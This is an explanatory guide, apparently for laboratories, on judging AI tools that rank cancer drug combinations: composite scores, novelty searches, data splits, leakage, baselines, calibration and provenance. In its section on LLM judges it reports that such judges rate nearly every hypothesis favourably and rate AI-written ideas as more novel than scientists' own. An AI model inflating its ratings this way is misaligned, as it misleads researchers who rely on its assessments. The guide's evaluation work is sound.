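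Nothing published supports comparing scores between genes, or concluding that the EGFR pairs at 9.0 are much better leads than the PIK3CA pairs at about 5. CoDHy builds a new graph for each question, so the difference may only reflect how many facts it retrieved. The score also doesn't separate the two kinds of evidence, since pairs from inferred similarity tie with pairs from recorded links in both lists.

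The second and third EGFR leads contain the same drug under two names, because AZD9291 was AstraZeneca's development code for osimertinib. If the graph also stores the two names separately, each entry has only some of the drug's links, and every calculation that uses those links is slightly wrong.

### Adding unlike things together

Composite scores are popular because users want one list, but a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a drug pair with strong graph evidence (10) and a safety score of 2 and a pair with weak graph evidence (4) and a safety score of 8 both get 6.0, although a pharmacologist would treat them very differently.

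Publishing a tool's weights makes it easier to work out what its scores measure. Joonan Lab's *Scoring Method* lists the weights for a tool that ranks single drugs. For instance, a drug gets a bonus of 0.30 for support in OncoKB, a curated database of cancer mutations and treatments, 0.20 for support from at least two sources, and 0.05 for a registered clinical trial. *Scoring Method* also warns users that the score is a heuristic. The developers compared their weights with seven alternatives and found that theirs gave the best balance of support from several sources and links to trials among the top drugs. Because the score includes bonuses for those same two properties, the comparison can confirm that the bonuses work as intended, but not that the top drugs are better treatments.

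Setting a minimum safety score is usually better than giving safety a weight in the overall score. A tool can remove any pair below the minimum and rank the rest by evidence, so a dangerous pair can't rank highly just because it is well documented. This only works if the safety score varies between pairs, and there is no sign that it does in CoDHy's published examples.

### Seven scenarios and 28 leads

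Younis and colleagues evaluated CoDHy on seven combinations of gene and cancer, such as KRAS in pancreatic cancer and ATM in prostate cancer. Neither of the two breast cancer examples above was among them. They compared the full system with a version that lacked Node2Vec and with the LLM alone. Four leads per scenario make 28 leads for each version, and converting the published percentages into counts gives:

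| Version | No PubMed hit for the pair | No PubMed hit for the pair with the cancer | At least one PubMed reference | First lead marked "proceed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoDHy | 10 of 28 | 20 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 4 of 7 |
| Without Node2Vec | 8 of 28 | about 19 of 28 | about 20 of 28 | 4 of 7 |
| LLM alone | 3 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 5 of 7 |

The clearest difference is in the first column, where the full system has 10 novel pairs and the LLM alone has 3, but even this difference is borderline. If the 28 leads were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 21% to 54% for the full system and 4% to 27% for the LLM, and two equally novel systems would differ by this much about 5% of the time. But the four leads in each scenario come from the same graph, so the evidence is closer to seven independent observations than to 28. It still seems likely that the graph leads the LLM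 to suggest fewer well-known pairs, because that is the effect one would expect it to have.

The sample is too small to show whether Node2Vec helps. The full system beat the version without it by two leads, a difference that one unusual scenario could produce. If the true rates were 36% and 29%, an evaluation would need about 670 leads per version, or nearly 170 scenarios, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The LLM alone does best in the last column, but only by one scenario.

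Some of the published numbers don't match their definitions. Proceed@1 is the share of scenarios in which the first lead has the verdict "proceed", and Proceed@3 is the share in which at least one of the first three does. Proceed@3 therefore can't be lower than Proceed@1, but the published Proceed@3 is lower for both the full system (0.52 against 0.57) and the LLM alone (0.57 against 0.71). A share of seven scenarios also can't equal 0.52. Eleven leads out of 21 would give that figure, so the developers probably calculated the share of all top-three leads marked "proceed", which is a reasonable measure but not the one they defined.

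There are smaller discrepancies too. The version without Node2Vec has a context novelty of 66.71%, which isn't a whole number of leads out of 28. The developers define diversity as the average number of unique pairs per scenario, which should be close to four, but they report values between 0.84 and 0.89. A buyer can find these problems with about ten minutes of arithmetic. They don't suggest that CoDHy's leads are bad, but anyone who relied on the definitions would misunderstand some of the results.

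### "Novel" means that a search found nothing

CoDHy's evaluation counts a pair as novel if a PubMed search for the two drug names returns no papers, and as novel in context if a search for the two names and the cancer type returns none. Both definitions are easy to apply, but each can count a known pair as novel or miss a pair that is novel.

A PubMed search can miss existing work because it covers titles and abstracts but generally not the full text, and the abstract of a large screen can't list thousands of pairs. A pair could therefore have measurements in the ALMANAC database and still count as novel. A search may also miss papers that use a different name for a drug. For example, "lapatinib AND AZD9291" may not find papers that call the second drug osimertinib. PubMed adds synonyms to some searches automatically, so the result can depend on details such as quotation marks around the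 names.

A search can also return irrelevant papers. A review that discusses two drugs in separate paragraphs counts as a hit even if nobody has ever combined them.

Cancer names are another weak point. The evaluation uses formal labels such as "Skin Cutaneous Melanoma", whereas most papers say "melanoma". If CoDHy searches for the label as written, it will miss many of these papers. This might explain why the LLM alone had only 3 novel pairs but 18 that were novel in context. The second measure is closer to what researchers want to know, and there the full system found only two more pairs than the LLM alone.

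Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, check novelty more carefully in a tool that proposes ideas for AI research. Their prompt requires an agent to search with at least three different wordings, read the closest papers and explain what the idea adds to them. They also caution that finding no similar work doesn't prove an idea is new. A laboratory could check drug pairs in a similar way by searching every name and code for each drug, then looking up the pair in the screening databases and PubMed.

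Novelty also conflicts with CoDHy's measure of evidence almost by definition. A pair with no PubMed hits can hardly have a PubMed paper about the pair to support it. In the table, the novel leads and the leads with a reference add up to 28 for the full system, about 28 without Node2Vec and 29 for the LLM alone. Younis and colleagues conclude that the full system achieves a better balance between novelty and evidence, but with these definitions a system gains one mostly by giving up the other. (Whether the cited papers support the leads is a separate question.)

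The ranking metrics have the same difficulty. One of them, mean reciprocal rank, gives a scenario 1 point if the first lead already has support in the literature, half a point if the second lead is the first with support, a third of a point if the third is, and so on. The LLM alone scores 0.93, which fits six scenarios with 1 point and one with half a point. Full CoDHy scores 0.74. Because the metric rewards known pairs, the lower score could mean that CoDHy has moved from retrieving known pairs to discovering new ones, as the developers believe, or that it makes more bad guesses. A program that picked drugs at random would also find few pairs with support in the literature, and would probably score even lower.

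### Tools that grade their own leads

The remaining measure of quality is how often CoDHy's second agent gives the verdict "proceed", so one part of the tool is judging another part's output. Younis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They call the verdict a proxy that makes large evaluations practical but can't fully replace expert judgement, and they describe human evaluation as important future work. They also warn that the LLM may invent facts despite the checks, and that errors or gaps in the graph can carry through to the leads.

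*HypoEvolve*, a system that ranks ideas for new uses of cancer drugs in a tournament, is one of the few tools whose own score can be compared with outside evidence. In each round it creates new hypotheses, has an LLM compare them with the old ones, and keeps the six that win most. The score rose in all 94 runs, from an average of 50 to 112, but some rise is almost inevitable when the same LLM both selects the hypotheses and scores them. The developers also checked the proposed drugs against DepMap, a database of laboratory experiments that switch off genes in cancer cells, and found that the match between drug and cancer had improved in 21 of 31 cancer types. The score therefore carried some information, but it also rose in every run for the other 10 cancer types, where the match did not improve.

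Outside evidence also needs checking. The developers first measured how strongly cancer cells depend on a drug's targets. On that measure, always answering "thalidomide" would rank first or tie for first in 30 of the 31 cancers, because targets that many kinds of cancer cell need scored highly. The developers corrected for this by subtracting each gene's typical importance across all cancers.

They also tried a constant answer on their second outside measure, an association score from the Open Targets database. They picked one drug using seven cancer types and proposed it for 27 others. That drug scored 0.483 on average, while the full system, which makes 206 LLM calls per run, scored 0.429. The full system scored higher on the corrected DepMap measure. Any developer of a combination tool can run a similar check with almost no effort by proposing the same well-studied pair for every cancer.

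How well an LLM can substitute for an expert judge depends on the model and the subject. The largest comparison, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who judged AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers. The LLM judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35, where 1 would be perfect). The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the LLMs scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Explicitly encouraging the LLMs to use extreme scores barely changed this. The LLMs also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rated them 6.67 and 4.36 respectively on a nine-point scale.

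Those judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. How well a judge does also depends on the subject, and biomedicine may be one of the harder ones. *Before the Action* (2026) compared an LLM judge's ranking of 16 models with a ranking based on experts' choices. The rank correlation was 0.97 for hypotheses in finance but 0.53 in biomedical science, although the top three models were the same. Neither study looked specifically at drug pairs.

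Using a different model as the judge removes the most obvious conflict of interest. *HypoKG* (2026), which evaluates biomedical hypotheses from a knowledge graph, has two models score each hypothesis and doesn't let any model grade its own output. Across 13,200 hypotheses, the two judges' total scores correlated at 0.78. They agreed least on whether the claims were in proportion to the evidence, which is what a laboratory most needs to know. Agreement between LLMs is also limited evidence that their scores are right, because models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes. Even strong judges can disagree. When Liu and colleagues tested whether their system could recover the key mechanism of later papers from earlier literature, GPT-6 Astra credited one version with recovering 21% of the targets, while Claude Opus 5.5 credited the same proposals with 11%.

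### Which faults a stronger model would mend

CoDHy's demo runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It is far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, so it would be unfair to judge the whole approach by the demo's mistakes. A current model would almost certainly identify AZD9291 as osimertinib. It would probably also question CoDHy's description of lapatinib plus AZD9291 as "dual pathway inhibition", since both drugs block EGFR. It might also flag ceritinib's place in a list for EGFR, since ceritinib mainly inhibits a different protein called ALK.

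The constant safety score is a less certain case. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of LLM judges in mathematics, found that two models from one family used most of a ten-point scale, while two from another gave scores close to 10. In the second family, the larger model's scores were more tightly bunched than the smaller model's. A developer who switches to a better model should therefore check the spread of the new scores before assuming the problem is gone.

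Other faults lie in the rules around the model, and a better LLM would not fix them. A rejected pair could still rank first if the score doesn't properly account for the verdict. Four pairs that reach the maximum for graph evidence would still tie, and strong graph evidence could offset a poor safety score when the two are averaged. "Novel" would still mean that a search found nothing. The developers could fix most of this with a few lines of code that move rejected pairs to the bottom, display ties as ties, and list evidence and safety in separate columns. A new model would also require a new evaluation, because the LLM alone would improve along with the full system and might no longer stick to well-known pairs. The result of 10 against 3 can't be assumed to hold for the new model.

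Younis and colleagues would reasonably answer that CoDHy was never meant to make decisions. They designed it for exploration, with a web interface where the researcher sets the scientific context, inspects intermediate results and refines the hypotheses. Each lead is shown with its evidence and verdict. The design suits that use, since a scientist who reads all four leads loses little if they are in the wrong order, and may get an idea from the third one. The score then adds little, and the developers could leave it out. It becomes a problem when someone uses it to choose between drug pairs without reading the entries, and showing a number like 4.91 encourages this.

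### Questions to ask about any tool's score

A buyer or reviewer can put these questions to the developer, and can answer several of them from a spreadsheet of past output.

1. What would the laboratory measure if the score were right? "An excess of at least 10 over Bliss in this cell line" is an answer that an experiment can contradict. "A promising pair" isn't.
2. Does every part of the score vary? Ask for the separate parts for at least fifty leads. A part that hardly changes isn't affecting the ranking, whatever its official weight.
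3. Can strong evidence make up for poor safety? If so, ask for a minimum safety level, or for separate columns.
4. Can a lead that the tool itself rejects come first?
5. Do scores mean the same for different genes and cancers? If the developer hasn't tested this, compare leads only within one list.
6. Who decided which leads were good in the evaluation? Laboratory results are best, followed by experts who didn't know which system had produced each lead. The tool's own verdict is the weakest of the three.
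7. How does a trivial answer score? Try random pairs, the same famous pair for every cancer, and one pair under two sets of drug names. The last two scores should be identical.
8. Where did the tool look before it called a pair novel? Ask which names, synonyms and databases it searched, and on what date.
9. How many cases lie behind each percentage? Convert the percentages into counts and check them against the definitions.
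10. What happens on a second run? If the top lead changes when nothing else has, run the tool several times and treat leads that keep trading places as tied.

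## Testing whether the predictions hold on unseen drugs and tumours

If a tool's score represents something a laboratory can measure, the team can check it against existing measurements before paying for new ones. They train the model on part of an existing screen and compare its predictions with the results they held out, called the test set. The rule for choosing the test set is called the split. The same model can look good under one split and barely better than chance under another, so a reported accuracy means little unless the split is also reported.

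### Which split answers which question

Each record in a synergy dataset describes two drugs in one cell line. The simplest test hides random records from the model during training, which makes the test easier than it looks. *DPASyn* (2025) uses a popular dataset of 13,243 records from only 38 drugs and 31 cell lines. Since 38 drugs make at most 703 pairs, the average pair appears in at least about 19 cell lines. When developers hide a random tenth of these records, the model has usually trained on the same pair in many other cell lines and can do well by repeating those results.

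That is a fair test for a tool that fills gaps in an incomplete screen. For other uses, developers have to keep whatever will be new when people use the tool out of the training data. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in several ways in *SynCell*, using 72,364 records on 124 drugs and 48 cell lines. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random synergistic record above a random non-synergistic one. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

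| What the developers hide | Question the test answers | SynCell's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | Can the tool fill gaps in our screen? | – |
| Drug pairs | Which untested pairs of familiar drugs should we try? | 0.796 |
| Cell lines | Will the predictions hold in a new tumour model? | 0.751 |
| One drug of each pair | What could we combine with this new compound? | 0.646 |
| Both drugs | Which pairs from a new library should we try? | 0.602 |
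| All cell lines from one organ | Will the predictions hold in another type of cancer? | – |
| A whole dataset | Will the tool work on our laboratory's measurements? | – |

SynCell loses about two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing when neither drug was in its training data. Its design is probably not the cause, because the next-best model in the comparison scored only 0.564 on the same test.

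A laboratory that fills spare wells with pairs of approved drugs in PANC-1 cells can usually rely on the second row of the table. By contrast, Pourmousa and colleagues trained their models on pairs of just 32 drugs, so in 96% of the 1.6 million candidate pairs, neither drug appeared in the combination data. Accuracy measured on a random split would have shown very little about how well the models predicted those pairs.

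Hiding drugs also uses up data quickly. If developers set aside a fifth of the drugs, 64% of all possible pairs contain none of them, 32% contain one and 4% contain two. To test pairs of two new drugs, developers train on the 64%, test on the 4% and discard the other 32%. With 124 drugs, the test set would contain about 300 pairs from 25 drugs, and a single unusual drug would affect 24 of those pairs. This fits Peng and colleagues' results, in which the standard deviation of the scores over five runs was 0.013 for new pairs of known drugs and 0.032 for pairs of new drugs.

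A drug left out of the training data is not truly new to the model if a close chemical relative remains there. Wang and Yao (2026), in *OOD-GraphLLM*, therefore separated drugs by their core chemical structure, so that the hidden drugs were unlike those in training. For test pairs with at least one hidden drug, their model's AUROC for Bliss synergy was 0.853, compared with 0.721 for the older model DeepSynergy. Their model's score is far higher than SynCell's, even though this test seems harder.

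The choice of records probably explains part of the difference. Wang and Yao kept only records with a synergy score of at least 10 or at most −10, so their model was neither trained nor tested on pairs that show little interaction, which make up much of a real candidate list. Their Bliss data contain about 125,500 of the database's 1.4 million records, although missing information about drugs or cells may account for some of the loss. Their definitions also allow the same hidden drugs to appear in both the test set and the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The score of 0.853 is useful for comparing models on the same data, but a laboratory shouldn't expect to match it on its own list.

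### High correlations without any knowledge of tumours

Researchers have examined misleading scores more closely for single drugs. In *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, Heo (2026) asked why a decade of increasingly elaborate models had stalled at a correlation of about 0.51 for unseen drugs. The main data came from the single-drug screen GDSC2, covering 233 drugs and 687 cell lines, and measured the concentration at which a drug has half its maximum effect on a cell line, on a logarithmic scale. Heo compared the published models with a predictor that always predicts a drug's average, whatever the cell line. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.837 with the measurements. *The specification game* had already reported a similar figure, 0.85.

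This predictor contains no information about tumours. It also uses the test drugs' own averages, which nobody has for an untested drug, so a real model shouldn't be expected to reach 0.837. The score does show how much knowing a drug's general potency can raise results on the usual measure.

Suppose, for example, that drug A has values of −3, −2 and −1 in three cell lines, and the much weaker drug B has 4, 5 and 6. A model that always predicts −2 for A and 5 for B gets a correlation of 0.97. A model that ranks the cell lines in reverse order for both drugs still gets 0.90.

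Heo's decomposition splits each measurement into the drug's average and the cell line's deviation from that average, and does the same with each prediction. If averages and deviations are roughly uncorrelated with each other, then

$$r_{\text{global}} \approx \omega_b\, r_{\text{between}} + \omega_w\, r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation for the drugs' averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ the correlation for the deviations. The weights $\omega_b$ and $\omega_w$ depend on how much of the spread, in both measurements and predictions, lies between drugs rather than within them. For the predictor of drug averages, $r_{\text{between}}$ is 1 and the second term is zero, so its global correlation is the standard deviation between drugs divided by the total standard deviation. Squaring 0.837 gives 0.70, so about 70% of the variance in these data comes from some drugs being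 more potent than others.

To remove the effect of potency differences between drugs, Heo calculated the correlation across cell lines separately for each drug and then averaged the results. A simple linear model with no information about the drug scored 0.645. Adding a description of the drug's chemical structure raised this to 0.646, and so did adding 2,048 random numbers. Adding lists of the drug's targets did no better. A neural network with 11.7 million parameters gained 0.008 from the chemical description. In three other datasets, the linear model gained between 0.001 and 0.017.

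Some cell lines are easy to kill with almost any drug, so a model can rank cell lines for a drug it has no information about. Ranking them by their average response to other drugs also gives 0.645.

Changing the training data helped much more. For seven drugs that act on EGFR signalling, training only on drugs of the same class raised the per-drug correlation from 0.425 to 0.799. Heo also tried measuring the new drug in a few cell lines and filling in the rest of its profile from drugs with similar results. Fifty measurements raised the average correlation from 0.645 to 0.701, but ten raised it only to 0.653. A laboratory with a new compound may therefore learn more from a small pilot screen than from software that describes the molecule in more detail.

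Heo's study doesn't cover combinations, and the 70% figure can't be applied to them because a synergy score already subtracts the effect of each drug alone. But a milder version of the same problem seems likely. If some drugs are synergistic with many partners, a model could score well overall by learning which drugs those are, without learning which tumours respond. Developers can check for this by calculating the correlation between predicted and measured synergy across cell lines, separately for each drug pair.

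### Simple baselines

A baseline is a deliberately simple method that a model has to beat. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (Bernett, Iversen and colleagues, 2026) compared published single-drug models with several baselines on one large screen. The screen has about 400,000 dose-response curves, but only 886 cell lines and 545 drugs. With a random split, a baseline that added the drug's average effect to the cell line's average effect explained 73.6% of the variance. About half the models did not do significantly better than this. A complex neural network called DIPK had a correlation of 0.91 overall but only 0.56 within drugs.

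For unseen cell lines, no model beat a well-tuned random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest explained only 19% of the variation left after removing the drug and cell-line averages. For unseen drugs, every model explained almost none of the variance. This is compatible with Heo's 0.645, because a model can rank cell lines correctly for a new drug and still estimate its potency badly.

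Simple methods also do well in some tests on drug pairs. *MD-Syn* (2025) reports that, for unseen drugs, three standard methods based on decision trees were slightly better on average than its own neural network, in both accuracy and a measure of precision.

DrEval doesn't support synergy prediction, but its averages baseline is easy to adapt to pairs:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + a_A + a_B + c$$

Here $\mu$ is the average synergy score in the training data, $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the amounts by which each drug's pairs tend to differ from that average, and $c$ is the same for the cell line. The term for a new drug or cell line is zero. A spreadsheet can calculate this, and a team should hesitate to pay for any tool that can't beat this formula on the split that matches their question.

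Accuracy can also be misleading when one label is far more common than the other, as in Wang and Yao's Loewe data. Two models tested there, AttenSyn and OOD-GraphLLM, had accuracies of 92.8% and 93.6%, but their AUROCs were 0.727 and 0.862. Giving every pair the common label would probably also be right about 93% of the time, but it would identify none of the pairs with the rarer label.

### How answers leak into training

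Data leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training or model selection, which inflates its measured performance. It can happen even when the developers never train on a test record. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with random labels, where there is nothing to learn and a sound test should give about 50% accuracy. When the researchers used all the labels to choose the most informative features before holding out test data, accuracy was 93.3%. When they instead chose the features separately within each training portion, it fell to 51.7%.

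Heo found another kind of leakage in the public code of three single-drug models, PASO, DeepCDR and DrugCell. A model changes with every pass through the training data, and the developers had kept the version that did best on the test set. Heo reproduced PASO's published correlation of 0.745, but a fair procedure gave an average of about 0.51 over ten test portions. Choosing the version on the test set accounted for 0.04 of the inflation, and reporting the best of the ten portions instead of the average accounted for another 0.20.

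The frequency of such errors is less certain. Heo cites a 2026 preprint by Amir Asiaee and colleagues, an audit that found leakage in 23 of 32 methods for predicting drug response. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* (Strauch, Azinfar and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure and says that other papers have cited the 23 methods more than 3,000 times. But all six of its authors also worked on the audit, so this isn't independent confirmation.

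Strauch and colleagues list the errors they counted as leakage. Some developers chose features before splitting the data, and some used the test set to decide when to stop training. Others held out only random records but claimed that their model works on unseen drugs or cell lines. This last error is arguably a false claim rather than a leak, and an audit that excluded it might find a lower rate. Heo's three examples make widespread leakage plausible, but the exact figure of 72% is less certain. That figure is for single-drug methods, and the rate for synergy models could be higher or lower.

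Inconsistent drug names are a less obvious way for test data to leak into training. *A cross-study analysis of drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (2021) warns that the same cell lines and drugs appear in several datasets under different names, so splitting the merged data by name puts training cases into the test set. For example, AZD9291 and osimertinib are the same drug, so a model trained on data labelled with one name and tested on data labelled with the other is not being tested on an unseen drug. Developers should convert every drug to a standard chemical identifier before splitting the data.

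The links in a knowledge graph can reveal information about the results a model is supposed to predict. If a developer hides a drug pair's synergy score but leaves a "treats breast cancer" link on both drugs, the model may still use those links to guess the score. Peng and colleagues kept disease links only for the drugs and cell lines in the training portion.

Shared benchmarks can also be flawed. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that an audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets found conflicting labels and leakage that can change which algorithm appears to work best.

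### Another laboratory's data

A tool's buyer usually has different equipment from the laboratory that produced its training data. In *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025) trained six single-drug models on each of five public screens and tested them on all five. They measured R², the share of the variance that a model explains, which is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the test data's average.

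Partin and colleagues found that UNO had the best average score when models were trained and tested on the same screen. UNO scored 0.841 when they trained and tested it on the largest screen, CTRPv2, but the same model scored 0.631 when they tested it on another screen, CCLE. That was one of the better results across screens. Many of the others were negative, and models trained on either of the two smallest screens (with 16 and 24 drugs) mostly had negative or near-zero scores on other screens. Partin and colleagues point out that their random splits may have inflated the scores within a screen, so the real drop may be smaller.

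To show that a model transfers between datasets, researchers need to train it on one and test it on another. *Drug Synergy Prediction via Residual Graph Isomorphism Networks and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) evaluates a synergy model on five public datasets and concludes that it generalises across them, which follows only if the model was tested this way. Good scores from training a fresh copy on each dataset would usefully show that the method can be retrained, but a buyer still wouldn't know how the finished product will perform on new equipment.

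Performance drops between screens partly because laboratories measure different things. One of the five screens estimated the number of living cells with a fluorescent dye, while others mainly measured ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Bernett and colleagues refitted the dose-response curves from every screen with the same software, but performance still fell considerably from one screen to another. According to *Revisiting inconsistency in large pharmacogenomic studies*, two large screens agreed much better on the cells' molecular profiles than on their responses to drugs. The researchers found new biomarkers that consistently predicted response for only around half of the drugs tested in both screens.

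If repeated measurements disagree, no model can match them all. Heo estimated the correlation between repeats at 0.754 and treated this as the highest correlation any model could reach. The estimate is based on only nine drugs, with values from 0.57 to 0.93. Heo also describes it inconsistently, in one place as agreement between two versions of the screen and in another as agreement within a single version.

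The true ceiling is probably higher. When two measurements have independent errors of the same size and correlate at 0.754, a perfect prediction would correlate with either one at 0.87, the square root of 0.754. That would also explain how the EGFR drugs could reach 0.799. So models for single drugs have more room to improve than Heo's figure suggests.

None of these comparisons involved pairs, and synergy scores should repeat less well than single-drug results because each combines at least three measurements. In the earlier example, drug A killed 40% of the cells and drug B 30%. Suppose each measurement, including the one for the combination, has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the Bliss excess is then

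$$\sqrt{5^2 + (0.7 \times 5)^2 + (0.6 \times 5)^2} \approx 6.8$$

With a cut-off of 10 points, about 7% of pairs with no true excess would be labelled synergistic by chance, and a pair with a true excess of exactly 10 would pass half the time. If only 5% of pairs are truly synergistic, the false labels would outnumber the true ones. Averaging over a grid of doses reduces random error but doesn't remove systematic differences between laboratories.

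A team can measure how reproducible synergy scores are by repeating about fifty drug pairs from an old screen and correlating the two sets of scores. If that correlation is 0.5, even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with either set, so a developer who reports 0.9 on similar data has probably made a mistake.

### When the language model may have read the answer

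An LLM's training text may contain the same results that a split holds out from the dataset. If the text includes a paper reporting that drugs A and B are synergistic, the tool can name the pair by reproducing that result, even if both drugs were removed from the synergy dataset.

Wang and Yao built OOD-GraphLLM on Galactica, an LLM trained on a large collection of scientific text. In their test on structurally unfamiliar drugs, the three systems that use LLMs had the highest AUROCs for Bliss synergy. Wang and Yao suggest that LLMs can use the meaning of biomedical text to generalise to new drug pairs. They may well be right, and this would be useful, since knowing that a drug blocks a certain protein helps with pairs nobody has tested. But the LLMs may instead have memorised published results, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

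A test can separate the two much better if it uses only results that appeared after the LLM's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. The team finds a screen whose results first became public after that date, asks the tool to rank the drug pairs, and compares the ranking with the measurements. It should use the complete screen, because a collection of newly published "promising combinations" contains few failures. If the tool can search the literature, the team has to block everything published after the cutoff. The same date limit applies to the knowledge graph and any other component.

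Running the same test on an older screen helps show how much the tool's results depend on memory. If the tool finds 60% of the synergistic pairs in a screen from before the cutoff but 25% in one from after it, with the same share of false alarms, memory is a likely explanation for the gap, although the newer drugs might also be harder to predict. Choosing screens with similar kinds of drugs makes the comparison fairer.

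A publication date after the LLM's training cutoff doesn't guarantee that the result was absent from its training text. Researchers often present a result at a conference or post a preprint long before the journal article appears, and a register entry for a planned trial can show that somebody thought a pair was promising. Providers also update their models, so a screen that was new to one version may be in the training text of the next. An old screen that the group never published avoids most of these problems, as long as nobody has uploaded it to the LLM's provider.

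### How many flagged pairs are real

A tool's positive predictive value is the share of the pairs it flags that are synergistic. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all candidate pairs that are synergistic, so a laboratory can't calculate it from the tool's sensitivity and specificity alone.

Take 1,000 pairs, of which 50 are synergistic, and a tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 30 of the 50 synergistic pairs. It also flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95. Of the 125 flagged pairs, 30 are real, so the positive predictive value is 24%. In general, with base rate $\pi$,

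$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

Measured base rates vary a great deal. Peng and colleagues give about 12% for SynCell's data, and the screens described earlier range from about 2.4% to 52%. The same tool would perform very differently on each of them:

| Base rate | Flagged out of 1,000 | Synergistic among the flagged | Positive predictive value | Improvement over random choice |
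|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (CLC-Pred Synergy) | 112 | 14 | 13% | 5.4 times |
| 5% (worked example) | 125 | 30 | 24% | 4.8 times |
| 12% (SynCell; Vis and colleagues) | 160 | 72 | 45% | 3.8 times |
| 52% (Pourmousa and colleagues) | 360 | 312 | 87% | 1.7 times |

The tool with the impressive 87% adds the least. A developer can therefore raise the advertised success rate just by testing on a set with many synergistic pairs, and a buyer should always ask for the base rate alongside it. (In practice, sensitivity and specificity would also change between these sets, because the researchers used different cut-offs and chose their drugs differently.)

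SynCell's test set for pairs of new drugs may contain a larger share of synergistic records than the base rate of 12%. Peng and colleagues report an average precision of 0.369 for these pairs, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all the points at which a user could stop going down the ranked list. With a base rate of 12% and an AUROC of 0.602, the expected average precision is about 0.17, assuming that the scores of synergistic and non-synergistic pairs follow bell curves of the same width. A value of 0.369 would fit a test set in which nearly 30% of the records are synergistic. Alternatively, the model might be unusually good at the very top of its list. The developers could settle the matter by publishing the base rate of each test set.

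When synergy is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than raising sensitivity. In the worked example, raising the sensitivity from 60% to 90% increases the positive predictive value from 24% to 32%. Raising the specificity from 90% to 97% instead increases it to 51%. A laboratory that can test only twenty pairs should look at the success rate among the twenty top-ranked pairs.

A test set with few synergistic pairs also gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. With 50 such pairs, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%, regardless of how many non-synergistic pairs the set contains. The interval would be wider if the same few drugs appeared in most of the 50 pairs.

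### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often drug pairs are synergistic. Of 200 pairs that it gives a probability of about 30%, around 60 should be synergistic. To check this, a team groups test predictions of similar probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of its pairs that were synergistic. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability wouldn't change it.

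Synergy models are especially likely to overestimate the probability of synergy. Because synergistic records are rare, developers often repeat them during training so that they have more influence on the model. Peng and colleagues repeated them until they were as numerous as the non-synergistic records, which raised their share of the training data from 12% to 50%. A model trained this way will tend to give probabilities as if half of all drug pairs were synergistic.

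If that is the only problem, the correction is simple. The team converts the probability to odds and multiplies by the odds of the true base rate:

$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1 - p_{\text{true}}} = \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{1 - p_{\text{model}}} \times \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. With a base rate of 12%, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.55, which is a probability of 35%. With a base rate of 5%, the probability is 17%. The correction does not change the order of the leads, but it lowers the number of hits that the laboratory should expect. Without it, the laboratory would expect eight hits from ten leads that each score 0.8. With it, the laboratory should expect three or four at a base rate of 12%, and one or two at 5%. At the 5% base rate, there is about a 15% chance that all ten fail, even if the tool is working as it should.

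## Checking the sources and explanations behind a lead

When synergy is rare, most of a tool's leads may fail even if the tool is working as it should. A laboratory can reject some of them before buying compounds by checking the reasons that many tools attach to their leads, such as a citation, a chain of database facts or a paragraph about mechanism. This might take an hour or two per lead, whereas testing the pair takes weeks.

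### What a researcher needs to see

A lead's provenance is the record of which sources, data, model version and steps produced it. For a hypothetical lead, a usable record could look like this:

> Lead 3: drug A with drug B in PANC-1 cells. Tool version 2.3, graph release of 4 May 2026, literature search on 12 October 2026.
>
> Source: drug A blocks protein X (paper 1, passage attached; PANC-1 cells, 0.5 micromolar).
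>
> Source: cells without protein X need protein Y to survive (paper 2, passage attached; colon cancer cells).
>
> Source: drug B blocks protein Y (drug database entry).
>
> Inferred: the two drugs together will kill more PANC-1 cells than either alone.
>
> Contrary evidence: paper 3 found no interaction between the drugs in a lung cancer cell line.
>
> Limits: the tool searched abstracts only and did not consider toxicity.

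The lead itself is the inferred step, and it has no source. This is normal, because a pair already shown to work in these cells wouldn't be much of a discovery. But the record also shows that one important fact comes from colon cancer and that the only direct test of the pair was negative. A tool could leave out all of this information by writing only "drugs A and B target complementary survival pathways" and citing the same three papers.

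Including the supporting passage saves most of the work of checking a source. Someone who has to find the relevant sentence in six long papers will probably read only the abstracts. The tool should show the line for contrary evidence even when it is empty, and list the searches it ran, because an empty line can mean either that no such evidence exists or that the tool never looked for it.

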